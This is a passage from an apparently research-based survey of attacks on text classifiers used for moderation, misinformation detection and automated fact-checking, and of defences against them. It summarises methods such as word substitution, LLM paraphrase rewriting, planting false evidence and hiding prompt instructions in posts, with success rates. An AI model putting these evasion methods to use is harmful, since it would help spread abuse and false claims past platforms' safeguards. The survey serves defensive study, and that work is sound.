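All the posts came from Chinese platforms, where sound-based disguises are especially common, so the percentages may not hold for other languages. The posts had also already escaped moderation, which makes them harder to detect than a random sample of harmful posts. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it does not measure false positives. AI companies have since replaced several of the models with newer ones, which may do better. The tests are stronger evidence that repeated attempts defeat a moderator than of how often this would happen on a given platform today.

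### Defences and what they cost

Text normalisation reverses known evasion tricks before a text reaches the detector. It can replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, delete invisible characters, restore missing spaces and correct spelling. In experiments by Gröndahl and colleagues on text with typing errors, a spellchecker raised the word-based network's F-score from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70. Another word-based classifier recovered only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with its original 0.69. Letter-based classifiers could ignore spaces, which made them immune to changed word boundaries and lowered their F-scores by at most 0.03.

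Normalisation can damage innocent texts. Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble would garble a post in Russian, and a spellchecker may turn an unusual surname into an insult. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spellchecking could increase false alarms through such errors. Restoring spaces is also ambiguous because, as Kahu and Ahuja note, a string of letters can often be split into words in several ways. Normalisation does not help against added harmless words or implied hostility.

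An operator can counter added words by scoring each sentence separately and using the highest score. The insult then keeps its full score however many friendly sentences surround it. But every extra sentence is another chance for a false positive. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless posts with twenty sentences. It will also miss hostility that only becomes clear when two sentences are read together.

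Adversarial training can help against any disguise that developers can generate. Bespalov and colleagues retrained their tweet classifier in two ways and ran ToxicTrap against each new version. Recall here is the share of unaltered tweets that receive the correct label, averaged over the three labels.

| Training | Attack success rate | Words changed | Recall on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
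| Ordinary | 72.2% | 19% | 0.71 |
| With examples from ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 33% | 0.72 |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6.1% | 33% | 0.64 |

Training the classifier on ToxicTrap's own examples did not noticeably worsen its performance on ordinary tweets, and the attack then had to change more words, which makes a post harder to read. Training on examples from five other attacks, with none from ToxicTrap, protected the classifier even better against ToxicTrap but made it worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

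The lower success rate in the last row may therefore be misleading, because it excludes tweets that the classifier already got wrong. If attackers altered 100 abusive tweets and recall on such tweets equaled the average in the table, the ordinary classifier would catch 71 before the attack and about 20 after it. The classifier trained on ToxicTrap would catch 64 after the attack, and the one trained on five other attacks would catch only 60. The real figures could differ, since recall on abusive tweets probably doesn't equal the average.

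Training a detector on one kind of altered text does not always protect it against others. Kang and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on each of their nine kinds of altered text. Each classifier did well on its own kind, but on many of the others it was no better than guessing. Training one classifier on the kinds in sequence did not solve the problem, because it lost some of what it had learned earlier. Its final accuracy was 78%, compared with 86% for a classifier trained on all nine kinds together.

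ContiGuard, a toxicity detector that learns new kinds of disguised text one by one, reached 86% accuracy. It keeps some old examples to train on and asks an LLM to explain what an altered text probably means. Without these explanations, accuracy was 82%. Updating the system for a new kind of disguise took as little as nine minutes with a fifth of the training data, but somebody has to notice the disguise and label examples first. Asking an LLM about every post is also slow. A version that checks posts without the LLM processes about 220 texts per second and still did well on a separate collection of disguised comments by real users.

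Platforms have plenty of real posts to train on, but these may not help if they do not resemble the attack. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, and repeated their attack. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model but rose slightly against the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. The models may have become better at recognising familiar violations, but the attack kept changing its strategy until it produced an unfamiliar one.

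People are much harder to fool with these disguises. In the check by Jian and colleagues, people recognised the harmful intent in 81% of the rewrites that had passed the moderators. But human review is slow. The experts who labelled the original posts got through about 100 in an eight-hour day. They also had to explain each disguise, but even if someone who only had to accept or reject posts worked ten times as fast, a platform with 100 million posts a day would need 100,000 reviewers to read them all.

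Reviewers still depend on flags and user reports. For the 5,002 posts in EvoHarmBench, the reports came only after other people had seen the posts. Reviewers' decisions can help retrain the detector, as long as attackers don't manage to feed it false decisions.

Operators can also make repeated attempts harder. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users after several of their posts score above the threshold, a milder form of the bans that Gilmer and colleagues discussed. Blocking helps against implied hostility as well as odd spellings, as long as the detector catches some of the attempts. The block has to take effect quickly, because the attack by Jian and colleagues made most of its progress in the first few rounds. It does nothing against someone who prepares the post on a surrogate model.

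## Evading misinformation classifiers that judge the wording

A classifier that receives only the text of an article cannot check whether the events in it took place. It gives the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the swimming pool" the same score whether or not the council held that vote. It can learn only how reliable and unreliable sources tend to write. "They are KILLING our pool and nobody will tell you why" sounds like an unreliable source, so the classifier may flag it even if the council really is closing the pool.

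### How a classifier learns style instead of truth

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled articles, and checking every statement in them would be a huge task. One large dataset of hyperpartisan news instead labels each article according to its publisher. Journalists at BuzzFeed and MediaBiasFactCheck.com rated the overall bias of each website, and every article from a hyperpartisan website, left-wing or right-wing, counts as non-credible. Przybyła and colleagues trained classifiers on 60,235 of these articles and explain that such data let a model learn the writing styles typical of credible and non-credible outlets. This method labels even an accurate, soberly written article from a hyperpartisan website as non-credible, and a mistaken report in a respectable newspaper as credible.

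Suppose 60% of articles from hyperpartisan websites have an emotive headline, compared with 10% of other articles, and the dataset has equal numbers of both. An article with an emotive headline then has a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, of coming from a hyperpartisan website. For an article without one, the probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. A classifier that used only this cue would flag articles with emotive headlines and pass the rest. A writer could evade it by toning down the headline while keeping every claim in the article.

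Real classifiers combine many cues, and an attacker does not know which ones matter. But an attacker who writes a false story in the style of a news agency from the start avoids most of these cues. This is an example of the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, and attack success rates do not count it.

Language models make text easy to restyle. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that change the style, sentiment or credibility cues of a false claim while preserving its deceptive meaning.

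### BODEGA: four tasks and 256 experiments

Until 2023, nearly every study of attacks on misinformation detectors used its own dataset, classifier and attack, so the results weren't comparable. Przybyła and colleagues built a common benchmark, BODEGA, which has four tasks with two labels each. The propaganda sentence that evaded detection after one word changed also comes from BODEGA.

| Task | What the classifier receives | What "non-credible" means | Training texts |
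|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | The website is hyperpartisan | 60,235 |
| Propaganda | One sentence | It contains at least one of 14 techniques | 12,675 |
| Fact-checking | A claim and passages from Wikipedia | The passages refute the claim | 172,763 |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | The thread starts with a rumour | 8,694 |

Only the fact-checking label concerns truth, and the classifier for that task does not have to find the evidence itself. The rumour classifiers were trained on threads about five events, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and tested on threads about a sixth, the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

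For each task, the researchers trained four victim models: a small neural network, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. They ran eight attacks on about 400 texts per task. In one setting, any change in the classifier's decision counted as a success. The other setting measured evasion by including only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged. With four tasks, four victims, eight attacks and two settings, there were 256 experiments.

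The attacker could see the classifier's score, send any number of queries and edit any part of the text. Assuming that the attacker can edit everything is reasonable for articles and propaganda, which the attacker writes. It is less reasonable for rumours, where the attacker can add replies from other accounts but cannot rewrite what strangers have posted. In the fact-checking task, the attacker would have to edit Wikipedia. Przybyła and colleagues point out that vandals and hoaxers do this, though other editors may undo the change.

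Each altered text receives the score

BODEGA score = decision changed (0 or 1) × semantic similarity × character similarity,

and the benchmark averages this over all texts. A model called BLEURT, designed to compare the output of systems such as translators with reference texts, estimates the semantic similarity. The character similarity is the edit-based measure introduced earlier. An attack that changes 90% of decisions with average similarities of 0.63 and 0.97 scores about 0.9 × 0.63 × 0.97, or 0.55.

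Because the score multiplies success rate by similarity, an attack cannot make up for lost meaning with a high success rate. The paraphrasing system SCPN changed 82% of decisions on news articles, but it scored 0.00 because its two similarity values were only 0.09 and 0.02. However, the character similarity term penalises a faithful paraphrase more than a changed date.

The table shows the best attack on each task when any changed decision counted, averaged over the four victims.

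| Task | Best attack | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Propaganda | Genetic search | 84% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 887 |
| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 860 |

On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK scored 0.46 with only 76 queries, so the extra 811 queries of the genetic search gained little.

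Przybyła and colleagues suggest that rumours were hardest to attack because a thread consists of many posts, each with its own signs of credibility, so an attacker has to change several of them. Tweets also differ from the well-formed text that BERT was trained on, so it suggests worse replacements. The low similarity may be partly measurement error, since BLEURT also has trouble with tweets.

#### When only evasion counts

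The percentages in the table also count credible texts that the attack made look non-credible and texts where the attack corrected the classifier's mistake, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The tasks rank differently when only evasion is counted. For rumours, the best scores against the four victim classifiers rose from 0.20–0.32 to 0.39–0.62, and the best attack on BERT needed 174 queries instead of 4,425. Propaganda also became easier to attack for three victims and stayed the same for BERT. Fact-checking became harder to attack for all four, as the best scores fell from 0.53–0.61 to 0.41–0.59, and hyperpartisan news became harder for three of the four.

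The make-up of the datasets may explain this pattern. Only 29% of the propaganda dataset and 33% of the rumour dataset are non-credible, compared with about half of each of the other two. A classifier trained mostly on credible text needs strong evidence before it flags anything, so an attacker who removes a little of that evidence may bring the score back below the threshold. To get credible text flagged, the attacker has to add evidence. If this is right, rumour detectors resisted the attacks in the first setting mainly because it is hard to make an ordinary thread look like a rumour, and that does not help against people who spread rumours.

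#### Larger models

The small neural network was the easiest classifier to evade in all four tasks. Among the other models, larger ones were not consistently more robust. In fact-checking, the larger Gemma was more accurate than BERT, with an F-score of 0.97 against 0.94, but it was easier to evade. The best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. BERT was also the most robust model for propaganda and rumours. For hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was much more robust, with an attack score of 0.31 compared with 0.57 for BERT.

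The comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the researchers fine-tuned the two models differently. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters for Gemma, at reduced precision, whereas they fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way. Still, the result shows that operators cannot assume a more accurate detector is harder to evade.

#### Reading the altered texts

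The researchers also read 80 altered texts, the 20 with the highest scores in each task, and judged that 82.5% of them kept their original meaning. This share is probably far above the average for all attacks, because these were the best results of a strong attack on the weakest victim.

The attacks substantially changed the meaning of eight of the rumours and five of the fact-checking texts, but only one of the 20 news articles and none of the propaganda sentences. A news article repeats its message, so losing one sentence doesn't change its overall meaning. In 13 of the articles, the attack distorted a few minor sentences but left the slant intact. One of these changes moved the fighting from "east" to "south" Aleppo. In a fact-checking text, a single number can be the whole claim. One attack changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987, which made the claim false and the classifier's new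 verdict correct. A rumour often appears only in the first post of a thread, so changing that post can remove the rumour entirely.

### A competition with human judges

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which six teams tried to improve on these attacks. The organisers added a fifth task, deciding whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The victim models were the small neural network, BERT, and a surprise model that the teams received a week before the deadline. Five tasks and three victims made 15 scenarios. The organisers assessed 53,544 altered texts, including those from two older attacks used for comparison.

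OpenFact won with an average BODEGA score of 0.75, and TextTrojaners came second with 0.71. BERT-ATTACK, the best of the older attacks, reached 0.43. The organisers then had people compare 100 examples from each team with the originals, all of them fact-checking texts that had fooled the surprise model. Two people judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of the table multiplies the share of decisions changed by the share judged to keep their meaning, which estimates how often an attempt produced a usable example.

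| Team | Main changes | Decisions changed | Meaning kept | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, word replacement | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | Word replacement | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word replacement | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word replacement and deletion | 100% | 7% | 7% |

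The human judges ranked the two teams with the highest automatic scores last, and they ranked SINAI, which was last in the automatic ranking, first. OpenFact's texts had an average semantic similarity of 0.82 to the originals, but nearly nine in ten no longer meant the same thing. The organisers found that OpenFact's attack had often changed times and places.

Text normalisation would undo most of the usable examples, leaving the attacker with word replacement, which produces a usable example 7% to 14% of the time. But these figures come from the task where single words matter most. Word replacement would probably keep the meaning of a partisan article or a propaganda sentence much more often, as it did in the 80 texts from BODEGA.

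TextTrojaners' method, BeamAttack, shows how a more thorough search can make an attack more likely to change a text's meaning. Unlike a greedy search, it keeps several promising versions of a text at once, and at each step it may replace a word, delete it or leave it alone. Fazla and colleagues later counted 6,503 successes, or 97% of all attempts in the 15 scenarios, and over a third of these successes changed only one word. However, BeamAttack's language model proposes any words that suit the sentence, including opposites, and the search keeps whichever word moves the classifier's score, which in fact-checking may well be the word that changes the facts.

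#### How the adversarially trained model fared

The surprise model was a version of RoBERTa with adversarial training. The organisers fine-tuned it, ran BERT-ATTACK on its training texts, and then trained it again on the original texts and the successful adversarial examples. BERT-ATTACK then changed 32% of the model's decisions on propaganda, compared with 70% for BERT, and 67% on hyperpartisan news, compared with 96% for BERT. In fact-checking, the attack was about as effective on both models, changing 79% of the surprise model's decisions and 77% of BERT's.

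The training helped much less against attacks the model had not seen. OpenFact still changed 93% of decisions on propaganda and 99% on hyperpartisan news, and TextTrojaners changed at least 87% in every task. However, TextTrojaners needed more queries, with an average of 10,287 for each propaganda sentence, compared with 4,097 against BERT. The organisers did not test RoBERTa without adversarial training, so some of this difference may come from RoBERTa itself.

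### An attacker that learns

The attacks so far start afresh with every text, while an organisation that spreads false stories for years can remember what worked. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, built an attacker with such a memory, XARELLO. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring:

1. The program picks a word or piece of a word and one of 20 possible replacements for it.
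2. It submits the new text and receives a reward of 1 if the classifier's decision changes. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the score moved in the right direction.
3. After five replacements, or as soon as it succeeds, it starts again from the original text. It makes five such attempts before it moves on to another text.
4. A neural network learns from the results to predict the reward of each replacement.

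After this adaptation phase, XARELLO uses what it has learned to attack new texts. The table compares XARELLO and BERT-ATTACK on attacks against BERT classifiers, counting any changed decision as a success.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: changed | Queries | XARELLO: changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 77% | 147 | Over 99% | 7 |
| Propaganda | 70% | 80 | 96% | 30 |
| Rumours | 44% | 774 | 44% | 632 |
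| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 648 | 58% | 564 |

Much of the gain on short texts comes from the learning. A version of XARELLO that skipped the adaptation phase changed 86% of fact-checking decisions and needed 74 queries. On long texts, five replacements rarely change the decision, so the program seldom receives the full reward and learns little. The smaller Gemma was again easier to attack than BERT, and XARELLO changed 99% of its propaganda decisions in 15 queries.

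XARELLO's query counts, like those of *RL-ATTACK*, leave out the practice phase, which matters if the attacker practises on the live classifier. XARELLO went through about 3,200 fact-checking texts 20 times, submitting each text 5 to 25 times per pass, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. It then saves about 139 queries per text compared with BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to alter at least 2,300 texts to save as many queries as the practice used. A new version of the classifier could also make the learned weaknesses useless. Przybyła and colleagues say that the danger depends on how well attackers retain their experience and how often platforms update their models.

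No human judges checked how many of XARELLO's texts kept their meaning. Its successful fact-checking examples had an average semantic similarity of 0.80, close to that of OpenFact's examples, so the figure of over 99% may include many claims whose facts changed. In the 67 altered propaganda sentences that the researchers analysed, XARELLO often replaced pieces of words, producing words that don't exist. Readers may dismiss some of these as typos, but others made the sentence ungrammatical.

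### Fifty queries

A social media user cannot submit hundreds of versions of the same post. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite estimates that platforms allow between 10 and 100 posts a day, and therefore give the attacker 50 queries per text. Their attack, TREPAT, described earlier, combines small edits taken from a language model's rephrasings. A simpler version submits the rephrasings whole. The table shows the share of decisions changed on BERT classifiers. The figures without a query limit come from the earlier experiments.

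| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, small edits, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rephrasings, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 70% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 77% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 44% | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 96% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

A limit of 50 queries stopped BERT-ATTACK on news articles, because the attack uses them all before it finishes ranking the words. Ranking the words at random instead raised its success rate from 0% to 11%. A query limit therefore protects long texts well against the older attacks but less well against TREPAT, whose language model can propose many plausible changes without querying the classifier. With 250 queries, BeamAttack overtook TREPAT in BODEGA score. Query limits usually apply to each account, so someone with five accounts could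 send 250 queries in a day.

Whole rephrasings fooled the classifier more often than small edits but strayed further from the original. For propaganda, their average semantic similarity to the original was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for small edits. Two linguists compared successful examples from TREPAT and the best rival attack. Where they had a preference, they found TREPAT better at preserving the meaning in 64% of propaganda sentences and 75% of news articles, and the other two tasks fell in between. The linguists only judged which text preserved the meaning better, so both may have lost it. In fact-checking, they considered the rival's language more natural in 60% of cases, partly because TREPAT tended to repeat information.

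The researchers tried six open language models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, and none was best on every task. The smallest did best on rumours and news articles, so the attack does not require a leading model. The most successful of the six instructions they tried asked for a less formal style for news and encyclopedia text and a more formal style for tweets. On news articles, asking for a less formal style instead of a plain rephrasing raised the BODEGA score from 0.142 to 0.178 with almost no change in semantic similarity, which fits the idea that the classifiers respond to style.

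It is less clear how much of this is evasion. About half of the news articles were credible, and a less formal style probably made some of them look partisan. Someone who wants to hide a partisan article would more likely need the opposite change. The attacker also saw the classifier's exact score after every query, as in the earlier experiments. A user who learns only that a post has disappeared would have less information, so 50 real attempts would probably achieve less than the table suggests.

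### Language models as judges of credibility

Like BERT, the Gemma classifiers in these experiments learned their task from labelled examples. With 50 queries, rephrasing the whole text changed 55% of the larger Gemma's fact-checking decisions, compared with 64% of BERT's. But it changed 75% of the larger Gemma's propaganda decisions, compared with 56% of BERT's.

An operator can also ask a language model whether a text is credible. Unlike a pure style classifier, the model can use facts from its training to reject a well-known falsehood even when it is soberly worded, but its training doesn't cover very recent events, such as last week's council vote. Wei and colleagues add that these models can be unreliable when a text conflicts with what they learned in training, and that they may accept an invalid argument because it sounds coherent. An attacker can also hide instructions to the model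 in the text, since the model receives the operator's instructions and the post as one prompt. Wei and colleagues surveyed the literature up to June 2026 and found relatively few studies of attacks on language models that detect misinformation, though the number was rising.

Developers can defend against restyling by having a language model rewrite their training articles in several styles while keeping the labels, so that tone no longer predicts the label. They can also train a model to represent what a text claims separately from how it is written, or to give an article and its restyled version similar representations. Wei and colleagues list such defences, but found none aimed specifically at false stories tailored to a particular reader or written to arouse fear or anger.

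Another defence is to detect text that a language model wrote. This may catch some campaigns, but it does not test credibility, because honest writers use language models too and people can write false stories without them.

Even a classifier that ignored style completely could not determine whether the council voted to close the pool. It could still recognise false stories that resemble ones in its training data, but checking a new claim requires a source outside the text. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide what human moderators look at first, not to make the final decision, but a false story written in a sober style would still be near the bottom of the moderators' list.

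## Evading fact-checking systems that look up evidence

A system that can search the council's website can find out whether the council voted to close the swimming pool. Someone spreading the false claim that it did can reword the claim so that the system searches badly or misreads what it finds, or tamper with the pages that the system will find.

### From claim to verdict

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey, describe four stages:

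1. Claim detection picks out statements that are worth checking.
2. Evidence retrieval searches an encyclopedia, an archive or the web for relevant passages.
3. Verdict prediction compares the claim with those passages and chooses a label.
4. Justification production writes an explanation of the verdict.

Suppose the council in fact voted to renovate the pool, and its minutes record the vote. The table shows how different failures affect the verdict on the false claim.

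| What goes wrong | What the system compares with the claim | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The minutes of Tuesday's meeting | Refuted |
| Claim detection skips the claim | Nothing | None |
| The search misses the minutes | Unrelated pages | Not enough information |
| The search finds the wrong document | Minutes of an old vote to close another pool | Supported |
| The model misreads the evidence | The right minutes | Supported |
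| Someone has planted a false report | The false report | Supported |

In the last case, the search and the comparison both work as intended. BODEGA's fact-checking task supplies the passages, so it tests only the comparison.

Rewording a false claim can help it escape refutation even if the model still compares claims with evidence equally well. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting claims in conversational language reduced the share of relevant pages that a search tool found from 90% to 72.2%. If a model refutes 95% of false claims when it has the right page, and none otherwise, the system refutes 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of false claims before the rewording and 68.6% after it.

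The harm then depends on the available labels. A system with three verdicts can answer "not enough information" when its search fails, which is less harmful than endorsing the claim. A system limited to "true" and "false" has to choose one even when it finds no evidence. Defaulting to "true" makes every failed search on a false claim a successful evasion, while defaulting to "false" makes the system reject true claims whenever it can't find the evidence.

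### Rewritten claims in FEVER 2.0

FEVER is a collection of over 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report on a competition in which some teams built fact-checking systems and others wrote claims to break them. Systems got credit only for giving the right verdict together with the right evidence. The organisers also checked whether the new claims were grammatical and correctly labelled, and rated each attack by its potency:

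potency = share of valid claims × average of (1 − system's score).

All eight systems did worse on the new claims. The system with the best score on ordinary claims fell from 68% to 36%. The most resilient one scored 37%, down from 57% on ordinary claims.

Many of these claims were not rewordings. Some required combining facts from several articles or doing arithmetic with dates, so the failures partly reflect skills the systems had never learned. The competition also included nine valid paraphrases of Wikipedia sentences. On average, the systems gave the right verdict on 43% of them, but no system found the right evidence for any of them, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the search worked. Nine claims are too few to estimate a rate.

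Checking validity matters a great deal for paraphrases. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, compared several attacks on earlier systems. Automatic paraphrasing had a potency of 22.3%, because only 34% of the paraphrases were valid. If every claim had counted as valid, its potency would have been 65.6%, the highest of the attacks compared. Unaltered claims scored 43.5%, because the systems already made many mistakes on them.

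### Tampering with the evidence

Attackers can mislead these systems by changing the evidence instead of the claim. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested this in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* by adding machine-written documents to the evidence or machine-written sentences to existing documents. Both methods significantly reduced the systems' accuracy.

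*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes hiding evidence from planting it. An attacker can hide evidence by altering a passage so that the search misses it or so that it no longer supports or refutes the claim. This usually changes the verdict to "not enough information", whether the claim is true or false. An attacker can also plant a passage that agrees with a false claim, which can change the verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

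An attacker needs control over the original page to hide evidence, but may only need to add a new page to plant it. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that a model could classify a false claim as supported even when the genuine evidence was still available. Both tactics have precedents on Wikipedia, where people have deleted mentions of political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

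Newer systems split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one, so a planted page about the whole claim may answer few of them. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore aimed planted evidence at the individual questions. When this planted evidence made up 1% of the total, it reversed 42.4% of the correct verdicts of one such system, DEFAME, and 46.0% of those of another, InFact. Each claim had 823 genuine items of evidence on average, so 1% was about eight items. A filter that removed suspiciously similar passages lowered both reversal rates to about 26%.

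These attacks would be harder on the open web than in the tests by He and colleagues, who put the planted items directly into a fixed collection. A real attacker would have to publish the items where a search engine finds them and ranks them highly, whereas an attacker who rewords a claim does not need to add anything to the evidence.

### Ten attempts at a political claim

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested rewording under conditions close to an ordinary user's. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase 500 political claims that the website PolitiFact had checked, keeping each claim's core assertion, and submitted up to ten versions of each to four fact-checking systems. The attacker saw only the answer "true" or "false". In the full version of the attack, GPT-4o also revised its approach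 after each failure.

The table shows the systems' accuracy on the original claims and the success rates of the attacks.

| System | How it finds evidence | Accuracy before | Paraphrase, fixed instructions | Paraphrase, full version | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.2% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 1.16% |
| ICL | Google Search | 71.2% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 3.90% |
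| Verifact | Google Search | 82.4% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 2.18% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching | 61.0% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 26.56% |

Bethany and colleagues calculate their margins of error for 500 claims, but the attack success rates only make sense as shares of the claims that each system judged correctly before the attack. Perplexity's 19.95% is 86 of 431 such claims. If the claims it had already got wrong stayed wrong, Perplexity still judged 345 of the 500 correctly after the attack, or 69%. By the same calculation, ICL and Verifact were each right about half the time, and ClaimBuster about 2% of the time.

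The rates count both false claims that passed as true and true claims that the systems rejected, so they don't measure evasion alone. The three modern systems also ran on language models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the rates may be different today.

#### Was the comparison fair?

The word-level attacks were tested at a large disadvantage. They need a classifier's scores, which the fact-checking systems did not provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a stand-in, a RoBERTa classifier that judges a claim only by its wording. They also allowed the attacks only ten queries, and Na and colleagues had found that such attacks rarely fool even simple classifiers within that limit.

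Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They argue that the version with fixed instructions shows the advantage of paraphrasing, since it does not learn from its failures. But that version still submitted up to ten rewrites to the real system and needed only one to succeed. A fairer comparison would have given ten attempts at the real system to a word-level attack that uses only labels, like the one by Guo and colleagues.

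Some successes may also be due to chance. A system built on a language model can give different answers to the same question. If its verdict on a claim were wrong at random 2% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one error in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of cases. Submitting each original claim ten times would have shown how often this happens.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, offer a more balanced comparison. They prepared rewrites of 1,642 claims using a substitute system with web search, then tested them on three other systems that had given no feedback. The rewrites succeeded on 18.8% to 31.4% of claims, compared with 4.3% to 12.1% for changes to spelling. Rewording the whole claim therefore seems to work better than small edits. Its success rate was about 1.6 to 3.5 times that of the best spelling attack on each system, a smaller advantage than the 8 to 19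 times found for the modern systems in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues.

ClaimBuster's 97.02% includes cases where the system answered "not enough information", which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. ClaimBuster often gave this answer to reworded claims because its keyword search found no match. The figure therefore reflects failed searches more than false claims that ClaimBuster endorsed.

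#### Did the rewrites keep their meaning?

GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged whether they kept the core assertion, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Two similarity measures from other model families provided a further check. Bethany and colleagues used human ratings of 200 pairs of claims to help set the thresholds for these measures, but no human rated the rewrites that fooled the systems.

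A paraphrase attack depends on checking that the meaning has stayed the same, and *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests that language models can do this badly. The study changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "some" to "all", and asked four language models whether the meaning was the same. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, but 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was reworded too. Across the four models, wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. The study was small, used longer passages, and did not test GPT-4o.

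Qualifiers are especially important for claims from PolitiFact, which rates them on a six-point scale. Bethany and colleagues reduced the scale to two labels, counting "mostly false" as false and "half true" as true. A slightly weaker version of a "mostly false" claim may therefore deserve the label "true", and a system that labels it true would not be making a mistake.

Ou and colleagues tested their attack after removing the check on meaning from its search. The verdict changed for 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% of claims counted as valid successes, because nearly half of the apparent successes had changed the claim's meaning too much.

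### Why some systems resisted better

Bethany and colleagues associate resistance with three properties: how a system finds its evidence, how closely it integrates search with comparison, and how accurate it is on ordinary claims. The evidence for this is only a correlation across four systems, which also use different language models. Verifact, for instance, ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that wrote the rewrites, and this may have made it easier to fool. To isolate the effect of the search, researchers would have to replace only that part of the system.

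The inference about accuracy is the weakest. Perplexity was the most accurate system and the hardest to fool, but Verifact was more accurate than ICL and easier to fool. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, the most accurate of the three systems, DEFAME (78.7%), had the highest attack success rate, and the least accurate, LEMMA (66.1%), had the lowest. Accuracy is also a poor measure of skill on PolitiFact's claims, because about 85% of those in the dataset are false. A program that always answered "false" would be more accurate than every system except Perplexity.

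Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that retrieval matters in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*. They tested the search for evidence separately from the comparison of claims with evidence, using claims from FEVER and the related dataset FEVEROUS that a language model had rewritten in persuasive language. The rewrites reduced the share of the right pages among the top five results by 16 to 17 percentage points for a keyword search and by 8 to 12 points for a search that compares meanings.

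A classifier that saw only the claim labeled about 31% of the rewritten false claims true. One that also saw the correct evidence did so for 7.0% on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, although the same rewrites led it to label many true claims false. Plain paraphrases reduced accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points when the classifiers had the correct evidence.

That protection weakens if the attacker can keep trying. When Leite and colleagues let the attacker choose the most effective of 15 rewrites for each claim, the success rates rose to 75.9% and 43.4%. Fifteen independent attempts at the single-rewrite rates of 7.0% and 3.9% would succeed at least once 66% and 45% of the time, so the number of attempts could explain most of the increase. Limiting how often a user can resubmit a claim may therefore help more than the single-rewrite rates suggest.

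### Simplifying the claim first

In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, the successful rewrites were harder to read than the originals. As a defence, the researchers had GPT-4o simplify the language of each rewrite before it went to the fact-checking system.

| System | Attack success before | With simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
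| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

These reductions probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker prepared the rewrites against systems without it. An attacker with ten attempts at a defended system could find out which rewrites still work after simplification.

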